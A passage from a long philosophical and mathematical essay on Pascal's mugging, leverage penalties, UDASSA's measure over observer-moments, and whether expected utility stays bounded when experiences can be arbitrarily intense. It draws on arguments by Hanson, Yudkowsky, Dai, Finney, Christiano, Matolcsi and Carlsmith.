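Other commenters on the 2007 essay had proposed giving a low prior probability to states in which many people are hurt. Hanson thought it might be more promising to assume that such states correlate only weakly with what any random person claims to be able to cause. *Pascal's Muggle* turns Hanson's suggestion into a counting argument.

Suppose that at most ten decisions settle any one person's fate, and that at most ten people share the responsibility for any one decision. Then each person's fate is in the hands of at most 100 people. A population of $n$ people therefore contains at most $100n$ pairs of a decider and someone whose fate that person decides. If $m$ people each decide the fates of $X$ others, they account for $mX$ of these pairs, so

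$$mX \le 100n, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{m}{n} \le \frac{100}{X}.$$

Someone who doesn't yet know which member of the population they are should assign probability at most $100/X$ to being one of these deciders. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It lowers the probability of occupying such a position within a world without changing the probability of the world itself. An agent can be sure that there are $10^{80}$ people and still doubt that those people depend on its decision.

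### Leverage and complexity together

The leverage penalty doesn't make the sum converge by itself. If we drop the factor of 100 and an agent has a $1/N$ chance of being able to save $N$ lives, that possibility adds exactly one life to the expected number, whatever $N$ is. There are infinitely many values of $N$, so the sum diverges. This can happen even when the probabilities sum to one, as in the St Petersburg game, where each prize has exactly the probability the penalty allows.

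*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates the same point with a joke about haggling. A mugger offers to save $N$ lives for five dollars, and his victim gives this a probability of exactly $1/N$, so five dollars buys one expected life. The victim asks whether the mugger would save $N/500$ lives for a penny instead. The probability of that is $500/N$, so a penny also buys one expected life, and the victim pays the penny.

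Yudkowsky's remedy is to apply both penalties. Let $K(h)$ be the complexity of hypothesis $h$, and let $N(h)$ be the number of lives that depend on the agent if $h$ is true. The expected number of lives at stake is then

$$\sum_h \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{N(h)}\,N(h) \;=\; \sum_h 2^{-K(h)} \;\le\; 1.$$

The number of lives $N$ in each term cancels with the factor of $1/N$, and by the Kraft inequality the remaining terms sum to at most 1. If the counting argument allows $100/N$ instead of $1/N$, the sum is at most 100.

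The playback programs made the expected number of paperclips diverge, but the penalty makes their contributions tiny if the objects are people whose lives depend on the agent. With $C = 1{,}000$, the hypothesis with $2^{1100}$ such people adds $2^{-1017}$ to the sum instead of $2^{83}$, and the hypothesis with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ adds $2^{-1029}$ instead of $2^{998{,}971}$. All the programs of this kind together add no more than about $2^{-1000}$.

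The penalty makes the agent's expected influence converge. The expected number of people who exist may still be infinite, because the penalty doesn't lower the probability of worlds with huge populations that the agent can't affect. Those worlds make no difference to a choice, since they hold the same number of people whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has to compare its actions world by world and average the differences. This method fails under the universal prior alone, because the positive and negative differences each have an infinite sum, but the leverage penalty makes both sums finite.

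### Dividing a world's weight among its nodes

The two penalties have separate origins, but Yudkowsky describes a reality in which both would hold. In it, every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. Each world has a total realness of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of its program. This total is split equally among the world's $N$ causal nodes, the elements of its web of causes and effects, so each node gets $2^{-K}/N$. Singling out one node among $N$ takes about $\log N$ bits, so the division has the same effect as adding a locator of that length to the world's program.

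Yudkowsky calls the divided quantity "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something he says he doesn't understand. He finds the picture not entirely implausible because quantum mechanics seems to work similarly, with a fixed total divided among branches. The picture requires worlds with finitely many nodes, or a rule for dividing a finite amount among infinitely many.

One commenter objected that nobody can test whether all mathematical structures exist, so the idea can't justify anything about how an AI should reason. Another replied that the example only needs the multiverse to be possible, because if the two penalties would be the true frequencies in some possible reality, they can't contradict each other. Yudkowsky agreed that this was mainly what he meant. But consistency is weak support for the penalties, since many priors that nobody would accept are also consistent.

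### Paperclips

In Hanson's count, a large $X$ makes deciders rare only because the affected people are in the same population as the deciders. Paperclips aren't in that population. In a world with ten people and $2^{1100}$ paperclips, where one person can destroy all the paperclips, the chance of being that person is 1/10. If the world's program has 1,017 bits, the hypothesis adds about $2^{80}$ paperclips to the agent's expected influence, and worlds with more paperclips add more. For an agent with a count objective, the sum diverges as it did without the penalty.

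Michael Vassar raised a similar problem in the 2007 discussion, where he had the mugger threaten an enormous factory farm of pigs instead of a population of humans. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* argues more generally that the penalty works only if moral worth goes with agency, because otherwise one can construct worlds full of beings that matter morally but make no decisions. The note suggests that this could even be an argument that only agents have moral worth. That argument wouldn't help a paperclip maximiser, because it values paperclips, which plainly aren't agents.

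Yudkowsky's version with causal nodes does cover paperclips, because they are made of nodes too. A world with $2^{1100}$ paperclips has at least $2^{1100}$ nodes, so the chance that a randomly chosen node belongs to the one person in control is at most a fixed multiple of $2^{-1100}$. This factor cancels the number of paperclips, as it did the number of lives.

This protection requires the agent to reason as if it could have been any node, including part of a paperclip or a stray atom in empty space. As a result, if two worlds contain the same number of observers like the agent, the one with more inanimate matter becomes less probable. Suppose one universe has $10^{80}$ atoms and another has only $10^{50}$, roughly an Earth's worth, and a painted sky. If each atom is one node, the larger universe starts with a handicap of a factor of $10^{30}$, or about 100 bits. Good astronomical evidence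 and simple laws of physics can make up for 100 bits, but the handicap exists only because of the choice to count nodes.

### One person with everything at stake

Hanson's count also doesn't penalize the offer made to Bostrom's Pascal, because only Pascal's own fate is at stake. Control over one person's future is ordinary, so if the mugger offers him $N$ happy days, the count gives no reason for the probability of receiving them to fall as $N$ grows.

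Counting observer-moments instead of observers solves the lifespan part of the problem. If Pascal lives for another $10^{18}$ days, he spends only a few of those moments in an alley with a mugger, so a randomly chosen moment is very unlikely to be the one that determines all the others. The node version gives the same answer, because every extra day of life needs more nodes.

Neither approach deals with a mugger who offers a single day of bliss $N$ times as intense as an ordinary happy day. That day contains no more moments than any other. It may not contain more nodes either, if a mind can store the strength of a feeling as a number and a larger number needs hardly any more machinery. The node version limits this offer only if the physical resources a feeling requires grow in proportion to its intensity, and that depends on how minds work, not on the penalty.

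### Worlds where great influence is common

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a world in which great influence isn't rare. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars and offers in return to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so receiving it is no great surprise, yet each refusal causes a googolplex of specks.

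The example works only if the harm to one person has no limit, which brings back the problem of intensity. If people keep refusing, the specks from up to a googolplex of earlier refusals all go to the few billion inhabitants of a late simulation. Each of them would have to suffer an unimaginable number of specks in one life.

A simpler world doesn't have this weakness. Suppose it contains $2^k$ people, each with a button that would kill everyone, and nobody has pressed one yet. Every inhabitant has power over $2^k$ lives, so nobody's position is special. Hanson's count doesn't apply, because it relies on about ten decisions settling a person's fate, and here $2^k$ decisions do. Counting nodes doesn't help either, since the people with buttons make up a fixed fraction of the nodes. An agent could still make its sum converge by dividing the probability by $2^k$, but it would have no other reason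 to do so.

### The Muggle

The title of Yudkowsky's post refers to someone who can't notice magic even when it happens in front of them. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and his victim replies that the prior probability of having that much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky. The victim still refuses, because overcoming that prior would take on the order of a googol bits of evidence, more than any human can receive. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could provide a likelihood ratio of at most $10^{10^{26}}$ to one. His own assumptions, a million bits per second with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error for each, give only about $10^{4 \times 10^{16}}$, but both figures are negligible compared with a googolplex.

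The same reasoning can also rule out well-supported physical theories. The victim's colleague later finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and everyone alive today would have some influence over whether that happens. The victim therefore rejects the equations, however well they fit the data.

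Yudkowsky's first reply is that ordinary large numbers cause no such trouble. Suppose the reachable universe could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that the $10^{11}$ humans who have lived so far will decide whether it does. Allowing a factor of ten for other equally important decisions, the prior probability of being one of these humans is about $10^{11} \times 10 / 10^{80} = 10^{-68}$, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. If only early humans have experiences like ours, we can get that evidence by looking around the room. An agent can overcome the penalty only if its experiences are as rare as the influence it claims to have. This is possible at $10^{80}$ but not at a googolplex, because far more people would hallucinate such an experience than would really have it.

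His other reply concerns what the victim does rather than believes. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, the probability of saving $N$ people rises from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, and the victim should pay. This holds for every $N$, so the mugger can strengthen his case with better evidence but not by naming a bigger number.

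This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty, although Yudkowsky says that the sum needs it. With both penalties, the expected number of lives after evidence $E$ is

$$P(h \mid E)\,N(h) \;=\; 2^{-K(h)}\,\frac{P(E \mid h)}{P(E)}.$$

$N$ still cancels, but the evidence must first make up for the complexity of the story. If a full description of the Matrix Lord takes 332 bits, the figure Yudkowsky uses earlier in the post, evidence of a billion to one brings the expected number of lives to about $10^{-91}$. The victim should keep the five dollars until the evidence approaches $10^{100}$ to one. This threshold is very high, but it is finite and doesn't depend on $N$, so evidence such as the torn sky can eventually change the victim's decision.

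Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone who pays the mugger while believing that the chance of doing any good is $10^9/N$. He says that if he saw the sky open, he would doubt his own prior. A reasoner with limited computing power can't work out everything its assumptions imply, so strong evidence for something it considered almost impossible suggests that it made a mistake. He admits that this rule is incoherent by Bayesian standards and not fully specified. The rule also removes the guarantee of convergence, because once the agent raises the probability of the mugger's story from $1/N$ to an ordinary value, $N$ no longer cancels and the size of the promise affects the expected utility again.

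### Beliefs that depend on what is at stake

Several readers of *Pascal's Muggle* considered the penalty an ad hoc fix. One asked why decision theory should be allowed to restrict which physical models are possible. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, using the example of the first atomic bomb. Before it was detonated, physicists had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't dismiss that outcome as improbable just because it would kill so many people, since how bad an outcome is doesn't make it less likely.

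Hanson's argument answers this because it concerns only how likely a given person is to be among the few who decide, not whether the air would burn. For a planet of two or three billion people, the penalty is at most about 30 bits, which anyone working on the bomb could overcome with the evidence they saw in the laboratory. The argument also doesn't favour people without influence. Someone who watches the mugging from across the street decides nothing, but standing next to a person who controls the fate of $N$ people is almost as rare as being that person. The onlooker and the victim have nearly the same evidence, so they should reach nearly the same probability.

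The answer covers only cases where the agent could have been one of the things it values. Hanson counts people, which is natural for an agent that cares about people. Paperclips require a count of nodes, and intensity would require a count of something else. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he divides realness among nodes partly because the sum then converges, and he ended by calling the problem wide open. An agent that divides its probabilities by $N$ for that reason is letting its goals shape its beliefs. It could instead divide its utilities by $N$ and keep the probabilities that the evidence supports.

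## How does weighting observer-moments by measure bound utility?

An agent that wants to shrink its utilities without changing its beliefs needs a rule for how much each thing it values should count. UDASSA provides such a rule for experiences. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and the cryptographer Hal Finney later described it in *Summary of UDASSA*.

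The name joins two assumptions. The Universal Distribution is the universal prior, applied to anything that a program can output. It determines the weight of each observer-moment, which is all the bound on utility requires. The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption is that an observer should form beliefs as if its present moment had been drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities set by their measure.

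### World plus locator

The measure of an observer-moment $s$ is the total weight of all the programs that output it:

$$w(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,V(p)=s} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where $V$ is the universal machine. One kind of program stores a complete record of the moment and prints it. Another generates a whole world from simple laws and then uses a locator to pick out the moment. Finney suspects that programs of the world-and-locator kind supply most of the measure of observers like us, because both of their parts can be short. Suppose the record takes a billion bits, the laws and starting conditions 2,000, and the locator 500. The world-and-locator program then has a weight of $2^{-2500}$, and the stored record has practically none.

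In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) applies this to his own case, saying that the shortest program for what he observes contains the laws of nature and a pointer to his place in the universe. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) also uses an observer program and derives Ockham's razor from a "universal self-sampling assumption" much like Finney's.

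Locators keep the total finite even in an infinite world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended UDASSA in 2011, gave the example of a moment whose step number, counted from some natural starting point, has 56 digits. Writing that number down takes about 185 bits, so the moment gets about $2^{-185}$ of the weight of its world's program. Later moments need longer numbers and get even less weight.

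### The bound

Let $U(s)$ be the intensity of observer-moment $s$, and let it be zero for anything that isn't an observer-moment. Total utility is then $\sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$. Each program has only one output, so its weight goes to only one $s$. The measures of all the moments therefore add up to no more than the weights of all the programs, which the Kraft inequality limits to one. If no moment has an intensity above $B$ in absolute value,

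$$\Bigl|\sum_s w(s)\,U(s)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_s w(s)\,|U(s)| \;\le\; B\sum_s w(s) \;\le\; B.$$

This holds however many moments there are. Total utility is therefore bounded, and its expectation exists whatever the agent believes.

Suppose the 1,017-bit playback program runs happy lives instead of making paperclips. To output a moment from one of those lives, a program must begin with the same 1,017 bits and continue with a locator. Programs that begin this way have a combined weight of at most $2^{-1017}$, so the lives add at most $B \times 2^{-1017}$ to utility.

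An action can change a measure, even though $w(s)$ is a mathematical quantity, because the agent's decision is a step in the world's program. In updateless decision theory, another of Dai's proposals, the agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure outputs wherever that procedure runs. Its choice then affects which moments the locators find.

Matolcsi uses the bound against Pascal's mugger. The five dollars the mugger wants would buy Matolcsi an ice cream, and the moments in which he and people in very similar situations eat theirs have some measure $m$. If the ice cream raises the intensity of those moments by $g$, keeping the money is worth $mg$. The mugger can offer an improvement of at most $2B$, the difference between the worst and best possible totals. If $m$ is $10^{-60}$ and $g$ is a hundredth of $B$, the best possible offer is $2 \times 10^{62}$ times as good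 as the ice cream. The mugger therefore can't offer something a googolplex times as good, but an agent that gave him one chance in $10^{50}$ of delivering the maximum would still pay. Whether the agent refuses an offer within the bound depends on its probabilities, as it does for any other agent.

### One observer and a million observers

Compare two worlds whose programs both have length $\ell$. One contains a single observer, who needs no locator. The other contains $2^{20}$ observers, about a million, each of whom needs a 20-bit locator. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each observer have just one moment. The lone observer has measure $2^{-\ell}$. Each observer in the crowded world has measure $2^{-(\ell+20)}$, and together they have

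$$2^{20} \times 2^{-(\ell+20)} = 2^{-\ell}.$$

The two worlds have the same total measure. If everyone in both has intensity 1, the worlds are equally good, although an agent that added up people would value the crowded one a million times more. If half the crowd drops to intensity −1, the crowded world's contribution falls to zero. Raising one crowd member's intensity by one unit does about a millionth as much good as raising the lone observer's. Value therefore behaves like a weighted average.

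The locators can have different lengths. An infinite population could use the codes 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, which give its members 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of the world's weight. The total is again $2^{-\ell}$, but the first person has as much weight as all the others combined.

The averaging also depends on whether the locator indexes observers or places. Twenty bits are enough to index observers. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, uses a different rule, which he credits to Dai, under which a moment's measure is the measure of its universe multiplied by the fraction of the universe's resources that the moment uses. Suppose the crowded world has $2^{30}$ places and observers occupy $2^{20}$ of them. A locator that indexes places needs 30 bits, so the crowd's total measure is only $2^{-(\ell+10)}$. Doubling the number of observers doubles that total, so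 value grows like a sum until every place is full, when it reaches the same ceiling of $2^{-\ell}$. Finney and Christiano both hold that two copies of a person have twice the measure of one.

Finney saw a difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. Locating one observer means specifying a branch, which can take an enormous number of bits, so each observer has almost no measure. He concluded that most of our measure might come from universes whose apparent randomness comes from a short pseudo-random program. Matolcsi finds this suspicious and prefers to treat hypotheses as simple probability distributions from which observations are samples. The example of the two worlds supports him. Splitting a world into $2^n$ branches adds $n$ bits to the description of each branch, but the branches together keep the world's whole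 weight. Finding oneself in a branch with a long, random-looking history is therefore not surprising.

### The exchange of 2013

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* agreed that Yudkowsky's division of realness among causal nodes was not exactly UDASSA. He suspected that the two differed only by a constant factor, because some universes contain tiny demons that duplicate every observer. When UDASSA is used within updateless decision theory, he wrote, a measure over observers is part of how the utility function is defined, since it determines how good a state of affairs is. Utility is guaranteed to be bounded because the measure is a probability measure, and he saw no problem with muggers either.

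Another commenter asked for a proper write-up, because it was not clear to him that weights summing to one made expected utility bounded. He wrote out the sum of $U(s)\,w(s)$ and agreed that it was bounded if the utility of each observer-moment was bounded. But he saw no reason to assume such a bound, since moments might be arbitrarily blissful instead of levelling off at some state of pure bliss. He also asked what would happen if $U$ counted the paperclips in a universe and did not depend on experiences at all.

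The first commenter conceded that utility is unbounded again if individual moments can be arbitrarily good, and that counting paperclips also brings the problem back. He suggested that the analogous approach would be to count the measure of paperclips.

His original guarantee was therefore too strong. A probability measure makes the weights sum to one but doesn't limit the numbers they multiply. Arbitrary bliss violates the assumption that $|U(s)| \le B$. A paperclip count belongs to a whole world, so it isn't part of the sum over moments. Only the weight of the world's program multiplies it, and no locator reduces it further.

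### Existence or care

Dai's essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. On one, the weights measure how real each world is. On another, all possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. Dai points out that both are arbitrary, since nothing seems to determine which worlds are more real or which ones to care about, and he has gone back and forth between them. The same choice of interpretation arises for weights on observer-moments.

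If measure is a degree of existence, the bound follows from a claim about reality. Matolcsi objects that nobody could observe such a quantity. If the far side of his room had very little of it, he would notice no difference when he walked over there. He adds that even if degrees of existence were real, an agent would still have to decide whether to care about things in proportion to them.

If measure is a degree of care, the bound follows from the agent's own preferences, and simplicity is only one possible basis for the weights. Matolcsi imagines ranking universes by how dramatic they are and giving weight 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. This also bounds utility if intensities are bounded and the moments within each universe divide its weight among them, because the derivation only requires the weights to total at most one. He finds dramaticness about as compelling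 as mathematical simplicity. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he treats the weights as part of his moral values and leaves their exact shape to be settled in a future period of long reflection.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) proposes a "Universal Algorithmic Ethics", which tries to derive how much we should care about mind-states from the assumption that a universal machine running a random program produces them all. The weight $w(b \mid a)$ is how much someone in mind-state $a$ should value the utility of mind-state $b$, which may be someone else's. The paper offers this as an answer to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's question of whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. But the weights guide only an agent that already wants to maximise the weighted total of everyone's utility. An egoist could accept all the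 weights and still assign zero utility to other people's moments.

### Which universal machine?

Measure depends on the choice of universal machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does. If it takes 100 bits to translate between two machines, a moment's measure can differ between them by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Finney worried that one object might have more measure than another on one machine but less on a different machine. He hoped that some machine would eventually prove to be the natural unit, but admitted that this was unlikely.

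Advocates of the universal prior usually reply that enough evidence makes the choice of machine irrelevant. Matolcsi answers that in practice his evidence is limited. On some machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a short program, and he wants a reason to reject that machine before he opens the door. The advocates' reply is even weaker for values than for predictions, because opening the door can correct a belief in Bigfoot, but no observation can show that a distant stranger's experience has less measure than one assumed.

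In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) casts doubt on the claim that the universal prior is universal. He builds on an argument by Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable prediction method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg compares this result with the common Bayesian view that every prior contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

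The bound holds on every machine, with the same $B$, but the choice of machine affects the ranking of options. If one option helps moment $s$ and another helps moment $t$ equally, the better option is the one that helps the moment with more measure, and which moment has more measure can depend on the machine.

Boltzmann brains are a concrete case. These observers form by chance out of thermal noise, complete with false memories, and in an infinitely long future they would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites work by Hutter and by Müller showing that observers who use a universal prior will take themselves to be ordinary, even if they know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Matolcsi first argued that Boltzmann brains barely matter, even all together, because locating one takes so many bits. A reader replied that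 a program could locate an ordinary person and then search the later chaos for the first exact match. The search might add only 20 bits, giving the match about a millionth of the person's measure. Matolcsi accepted the correction but still considers that weight negligible. The reader added that a machine with the search built in would give the Boltzmann brain more weight than the person, and that no further observation would reverse this.

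### Thick computers

Christiano considered a simulated mind running on a computer two atoms thick. Someone splits the computer into two working computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. Either the thick computer already counted for as much as the two thin ones together, or the split creates extra moral weight. If the split creates it, there should be a point at which this happens. He could find no good candidate, since the layers might have been able to run independently all along, or might touch only now and then.

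UDASSA seems to avoid the problem. A locator can point to either layer of the thick computer, so twice as many programs output the thick computer's experiences as output a single thin computer's. Splitting the thick computer doesn't change the number of programs.

The drawback is that a computer's thickness now matters for its own sake. Dai asked whether someone living on the thick computer would be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin flip decide whether to shut the simulation down. Both options would halve the expected measure of that person's future, but the person would not notice the move. He noted that the problem is less serious if measure represents how much an agent cares, because that need not match the universal prior exactly.

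Another reader doubted that UDASSA has this consequence. The locator could be a short program that finds the computer at an early time and then tracks it, rather than a set of coordinates. Shaving a layer off the computer hardly lengthens such a program, so the mind keeps nearly all its measure. If the computer splits into two working halves, the program needs an extra bit to specify which half to follow, and the measure divides between them. Whether UDASSA has this consequence therefore depends on which locators are shortest, and nobody has worked that out.

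### Dai's case against self-selection

Dai later gave up the view. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him into a computer and will support his wife and children financially if he correctly guesses whether a fair ten-sided die shows 0. If the die shows 0, the scientist makes 90 copies of him before he answers. The copies run identically, so they must all give the same answer.

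By the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption, he should be 91% confident that the die shows 0, because 91 of the 100 versions of him across the ten equally likely outcomes are in the world where it does. But he would answer "no", because then his family gets support in nine of the ten worlds. He concludes that the measure of the outcomes he cares about matters, rather than his own measure.

Finney objected that the copies might live apart for hours or days before answering. Each copy would then find it compelling to think it was in the larger group, but would still answer "no" for the family's sake. He argued that if people set their subjective probability aside even when it is plainly right, Dai's case can't show that the probability is wrong. Dai replied that this was his point, because if the right choice never depends on the probability, there is no need to compute it.

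The objection does not affect measure-weighted utility, because that sum already includes the measure of outcomes. If the utility comes from the family's experiences, "no" is favored nine to one. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, said that a selfish reward would change the problem. If each copy received a treat for a correct guess, "yes" would be favored 91 to 9, and the weighted sum gives that answer too.

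*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) develops a similar approach, in which agents choose by the results of their decisions and don't need a probability of being one observer or another. The paper notes that the self-indication assumption, a rival rule that favours worlds with more observers, breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. Anthropic decision theory can still work then if utilities are bounded. The paper adds that having finitely many options would also be enough, but this can't be right for every utility function, because the St Petersburg and Petrograd games are only two options and expected utility can't rank them, since it is infinite for both.

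### Carlsmith's rooms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what UDASSA implies. The shortest program for an observer-moment may not divide into a world and a locator. Even if it does, the shortest locator could pick people out by the size of their hats, by prime numbers on their doors or by something nobody has thought of. He says that guessing doesn't approximate the ideal calculation, because we can't make even a rough version of it.

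He also finds the likely consequences unattractive. Suppose God creates a million identical people in numbered rooms, and each person's locator is their room number in binary. Carlsmith uses a machine whose programs are written with three possible symbols, so each extra symbol divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than room 1, so its occupant has 1/27 the measure of room 1's occupant.

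Suppose that God wakes the same person once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. By this measure, the person should be 75% confident of being in room 1. A bet that pays \$30 in room 1 and costs \$70 in room 2 then has an expected value of 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = 5 dollars. But a person who accepts it in both rooms always loses \$40 in total.

Interpreting measure as how much we care about each observer-moment doesn't make this weighting much more appealing. It would mean giving the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100. Carlsmith compares this to caring more about people with green hats.

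Yet he concedes that some inequality may be unavoidable in infinite worlds. If infinitely many people each get the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, nobody counts. Weights that total at most one must therefore favour some people over others, even if those people are alike. Rejecting such weights also creates problems. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith writes that impossibility results force us to give up some otherwise plausible ethical principles, and that the known proposals for ranking infinite worlds tend to leave many choices undecided or violate such principles. Unequal weights would be easier to accept if they mattered only in enormous populations, but under the locators Carlsmith considers, they already matter with two rooms.

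### Making a moment easier to find

Matolcsi's series adds the problem that agents who act on the measure can raise a moment's measure by making it easier to locate. In a universe full of civilisations, "the people beside the largest golden obelisk" might be a much shorter locator than coordinates. If it saved 60 bits, a party around the obelisk would have $2^{60}$ times as much measure as the same party elsewhere. Other civilisations would then build larger obelisks. At first everyone might gain, because the obelisks draw measure away from dead matter, but Matolcsi expects the race to become almost zero-sum and consume a lot of resources.

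In another of his examples, people design an ideal world with unlimited time and resources and write a program for it that includes uploads of their brains. The program is so long that the world has almost no measure, and they can't run it because their universe will run out of energy. Instead, they print copies of its text throughout the galaxies. A short program can now simulate their universe, find the most common text in it and run that text as a program. The ideal world therefore gains a great deal of measure.

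A reader suggested Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also penalises programs for long running times. Matolcsi doubts that it helps because, as he understands it, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Beings who lived when the universe was half its present age would have about a one-bit advantage over us, and a larger obelisk would easily make up for that.

He prefers to interpret a moment's measure as how much he cares about it, and he does not care more about a moment because someone built an obelisk next to it. If such exceptions only lower weights, the total weight cannot rise above one, so utility stays bounded.

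## What happens to the bound if one experience can be arbitrarily intense?

The bound on total utility under UDASSA depends on the ceiling $B$ on intensity. Suppose there is no ceiling: every observer-moment has a finite intensity, but for any number you name, some possible moment exceeds it. Total utility then exists only if

$$\sum_s w(s)\,|U(s)| < \infty.$$

This is the integrability condition with measure in place of probability. Learning more may give an agent a finite expectation, because evidence can rule out some of the worlds that make the expectation diverge. But evidence can't remove terms from this sum, which covers the moments of all possible worlds. If the sum diverges, it diverges even for an agent that knows the measure and intensity of every moment.

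### When a falling measure is enough

Suppose observer-moments are sorted into levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the moments at level $k$ have total measure $4^{-k}$. If each moment at level $k$ has intensity $2^k$, the total intensity weighted by measure is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1, although there is no most intense moment. With intensities of $3^k$ the total is 3. With intensities of $4^k$ every level adds 1, so the sum is infinite. The boundary between finite and infinite totals lies just below $4^k$. Intensities of $4^k/k^2$ give a total of about 1.64, while $4^k/k$ gives the harmonic series, which diverges.

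Experiences can be arbitrarily intense without making the total infinite, provided their measure falls fast enough as intensity rises. For one bound to cover all the agent's options, the agent must also be unable to raise the measure of level $k$ above $4^{-k}$. Otherwise each option could have a finite total, but some totals could exceed any proposed bound. A landmark that made the most intense moments easier to locate would break this condition by raising their measure.

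### The universal measure falls too slowly

Under the universal prior, measure doesn't fall by a factor of four per level, or by any fixed factor, because naming a level is cheap. Imagine a family of artificial minds in which one program can construct the experience $s_k$ from the number $k$. The program has a fixed length, and $k$ adds about $\log k + 2\log\log k$ bits. For some positive constant $c$, the measure of $s_k$ is therefore at least

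$$\frac{c}{k\,(\log k)^2}.$$

Levin proves a more general inequality in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), the English translation of a 1971 dissertation. Let $a$ be the length of the shortest program for a string, where programs need not be self-delimiting. Then the string's universal probability is at least a constant times $2^{-a}/a^2$. At most $2^a$ strings have a shortest program of length $a$, so weights of this size add up to at most $1/a^2$ for each $a$, and to a finite total over all $a$. The universal prior can therefore give every string at least a constant times this weight. Since a number $k$ has a program of about $\log k$ bits, the bound on the measure of $s_k$ follows.

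At level 1,000, $4^{-k}$ is about $10^{-602}$, while $1/(k \log^2 k)$ is about one in 100,000. If $s_k$ has intensity $k$, it contributes at least $c/\log^2 k$, and the sum of these terms is infinite. The sum still diverges if the intensity is only $\log k$, but slowly. Leaving out the factor $c$, levels 2 to a million contribute about 2.4, and levels 2 to $10^{80}$ about 4.2.

For an intensity of $\log\log k$, this bound on measure isn't strong enough to show divergence, because the series it gives converges. But a program can name the intensity it wants instead of the level. Let it work through $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$ and output the first experience whose intensity is at least $2^j$. It has to contain $j$, which may be a tiny number even if the level it finds is astronomical. That experience contributes at least

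$$\frac{c'\,2^j}{j\,(\log j)^2}$$

for another constant $c'$, and these terms grow without limit. The search works for any computable intensity with no ceiling, however slowly it grows.

Suppose intensity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of neurons in a mind. A brain with $10^{11}$ neurons, roughly the human number, has an intensity of about 37. A mind a thousand times as intense needs about $10^{11{,}000}$ neurons, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it is physically impossible here. But a program for another world can specify the number $10^{11{,}000}$ in a few dozen bits, and the universal prior does not lower a program's weight for the size of the mind it produces.

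Tadaki's argument about Kolmogorov complexity also gives a shorter proof. With any computable, nonnegative intensity $U(s)$ in place of $K(s)$, the same argument proves that the total under the universal measure is finite only if $U(s)$ is bounded. De Blanc found the same condition for the expected utility of computable utility functions.

### Experiences whose intensity no program can compute

These arguments require only that some describable experiences have intensities with a computable lower bound, and that this bound can be arbitrarily high across those experiences. They don't require a program that measures the intensity of every possible experience. The program that computes the lower bound may run forever on some descriptions. A lemma in de Blanc's 2009 paper handles this by running the program on every input for every number of steps, in an order that eventually reaches each combination.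 The search therefore never gets stuck on one input, and it finds a description of an experience more intense than any given threshold.

The assumption could be false. Perhaps no program can work out from a description of a brain state how intense the experience is, or even a minimum for its intensity. A program then could not find very intense experiences by searching for them, and those experiences might have so little measure that the total is finite.

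Such an intensity function exists mathematically, and it is built like the utility function that counted thresholds of paperclips. We can list all observer-moments in some order and mark positions after which the remaining moments have a combined measure of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the intensity of a moment is the number of marks before it, intensity has no ceiling, but the total weighted by measure is at most 1. Nobody has a reason to think pleasure or pain behaves like this. The function depends on the measure of everything else in the list, and we built it to make the sum converge.

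An uncomputable intensity doesn't guarantee a finite total either. If richer experiences are more intense, and richness is Kolmogorov complexity, the total is infinite by Tadaki's theorem. The theorem covers any infinite set of strings that a program can list, so it still applies when the total includes only observer-moments, provided a program can list their descriptions.

### Bliss, suffering and both

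If bliss is unlimited but suffering can't be worse than −1, the negative terms sum to at least −1 and the positive terms sum to $+\infty$, so total utility is $+\infty$. If only suffering is unlimited, the total is $-\infty$. An agent that chose by these totals would be indifferent between preventing a torture and committing one. If both are unlimited, the total is undefined.

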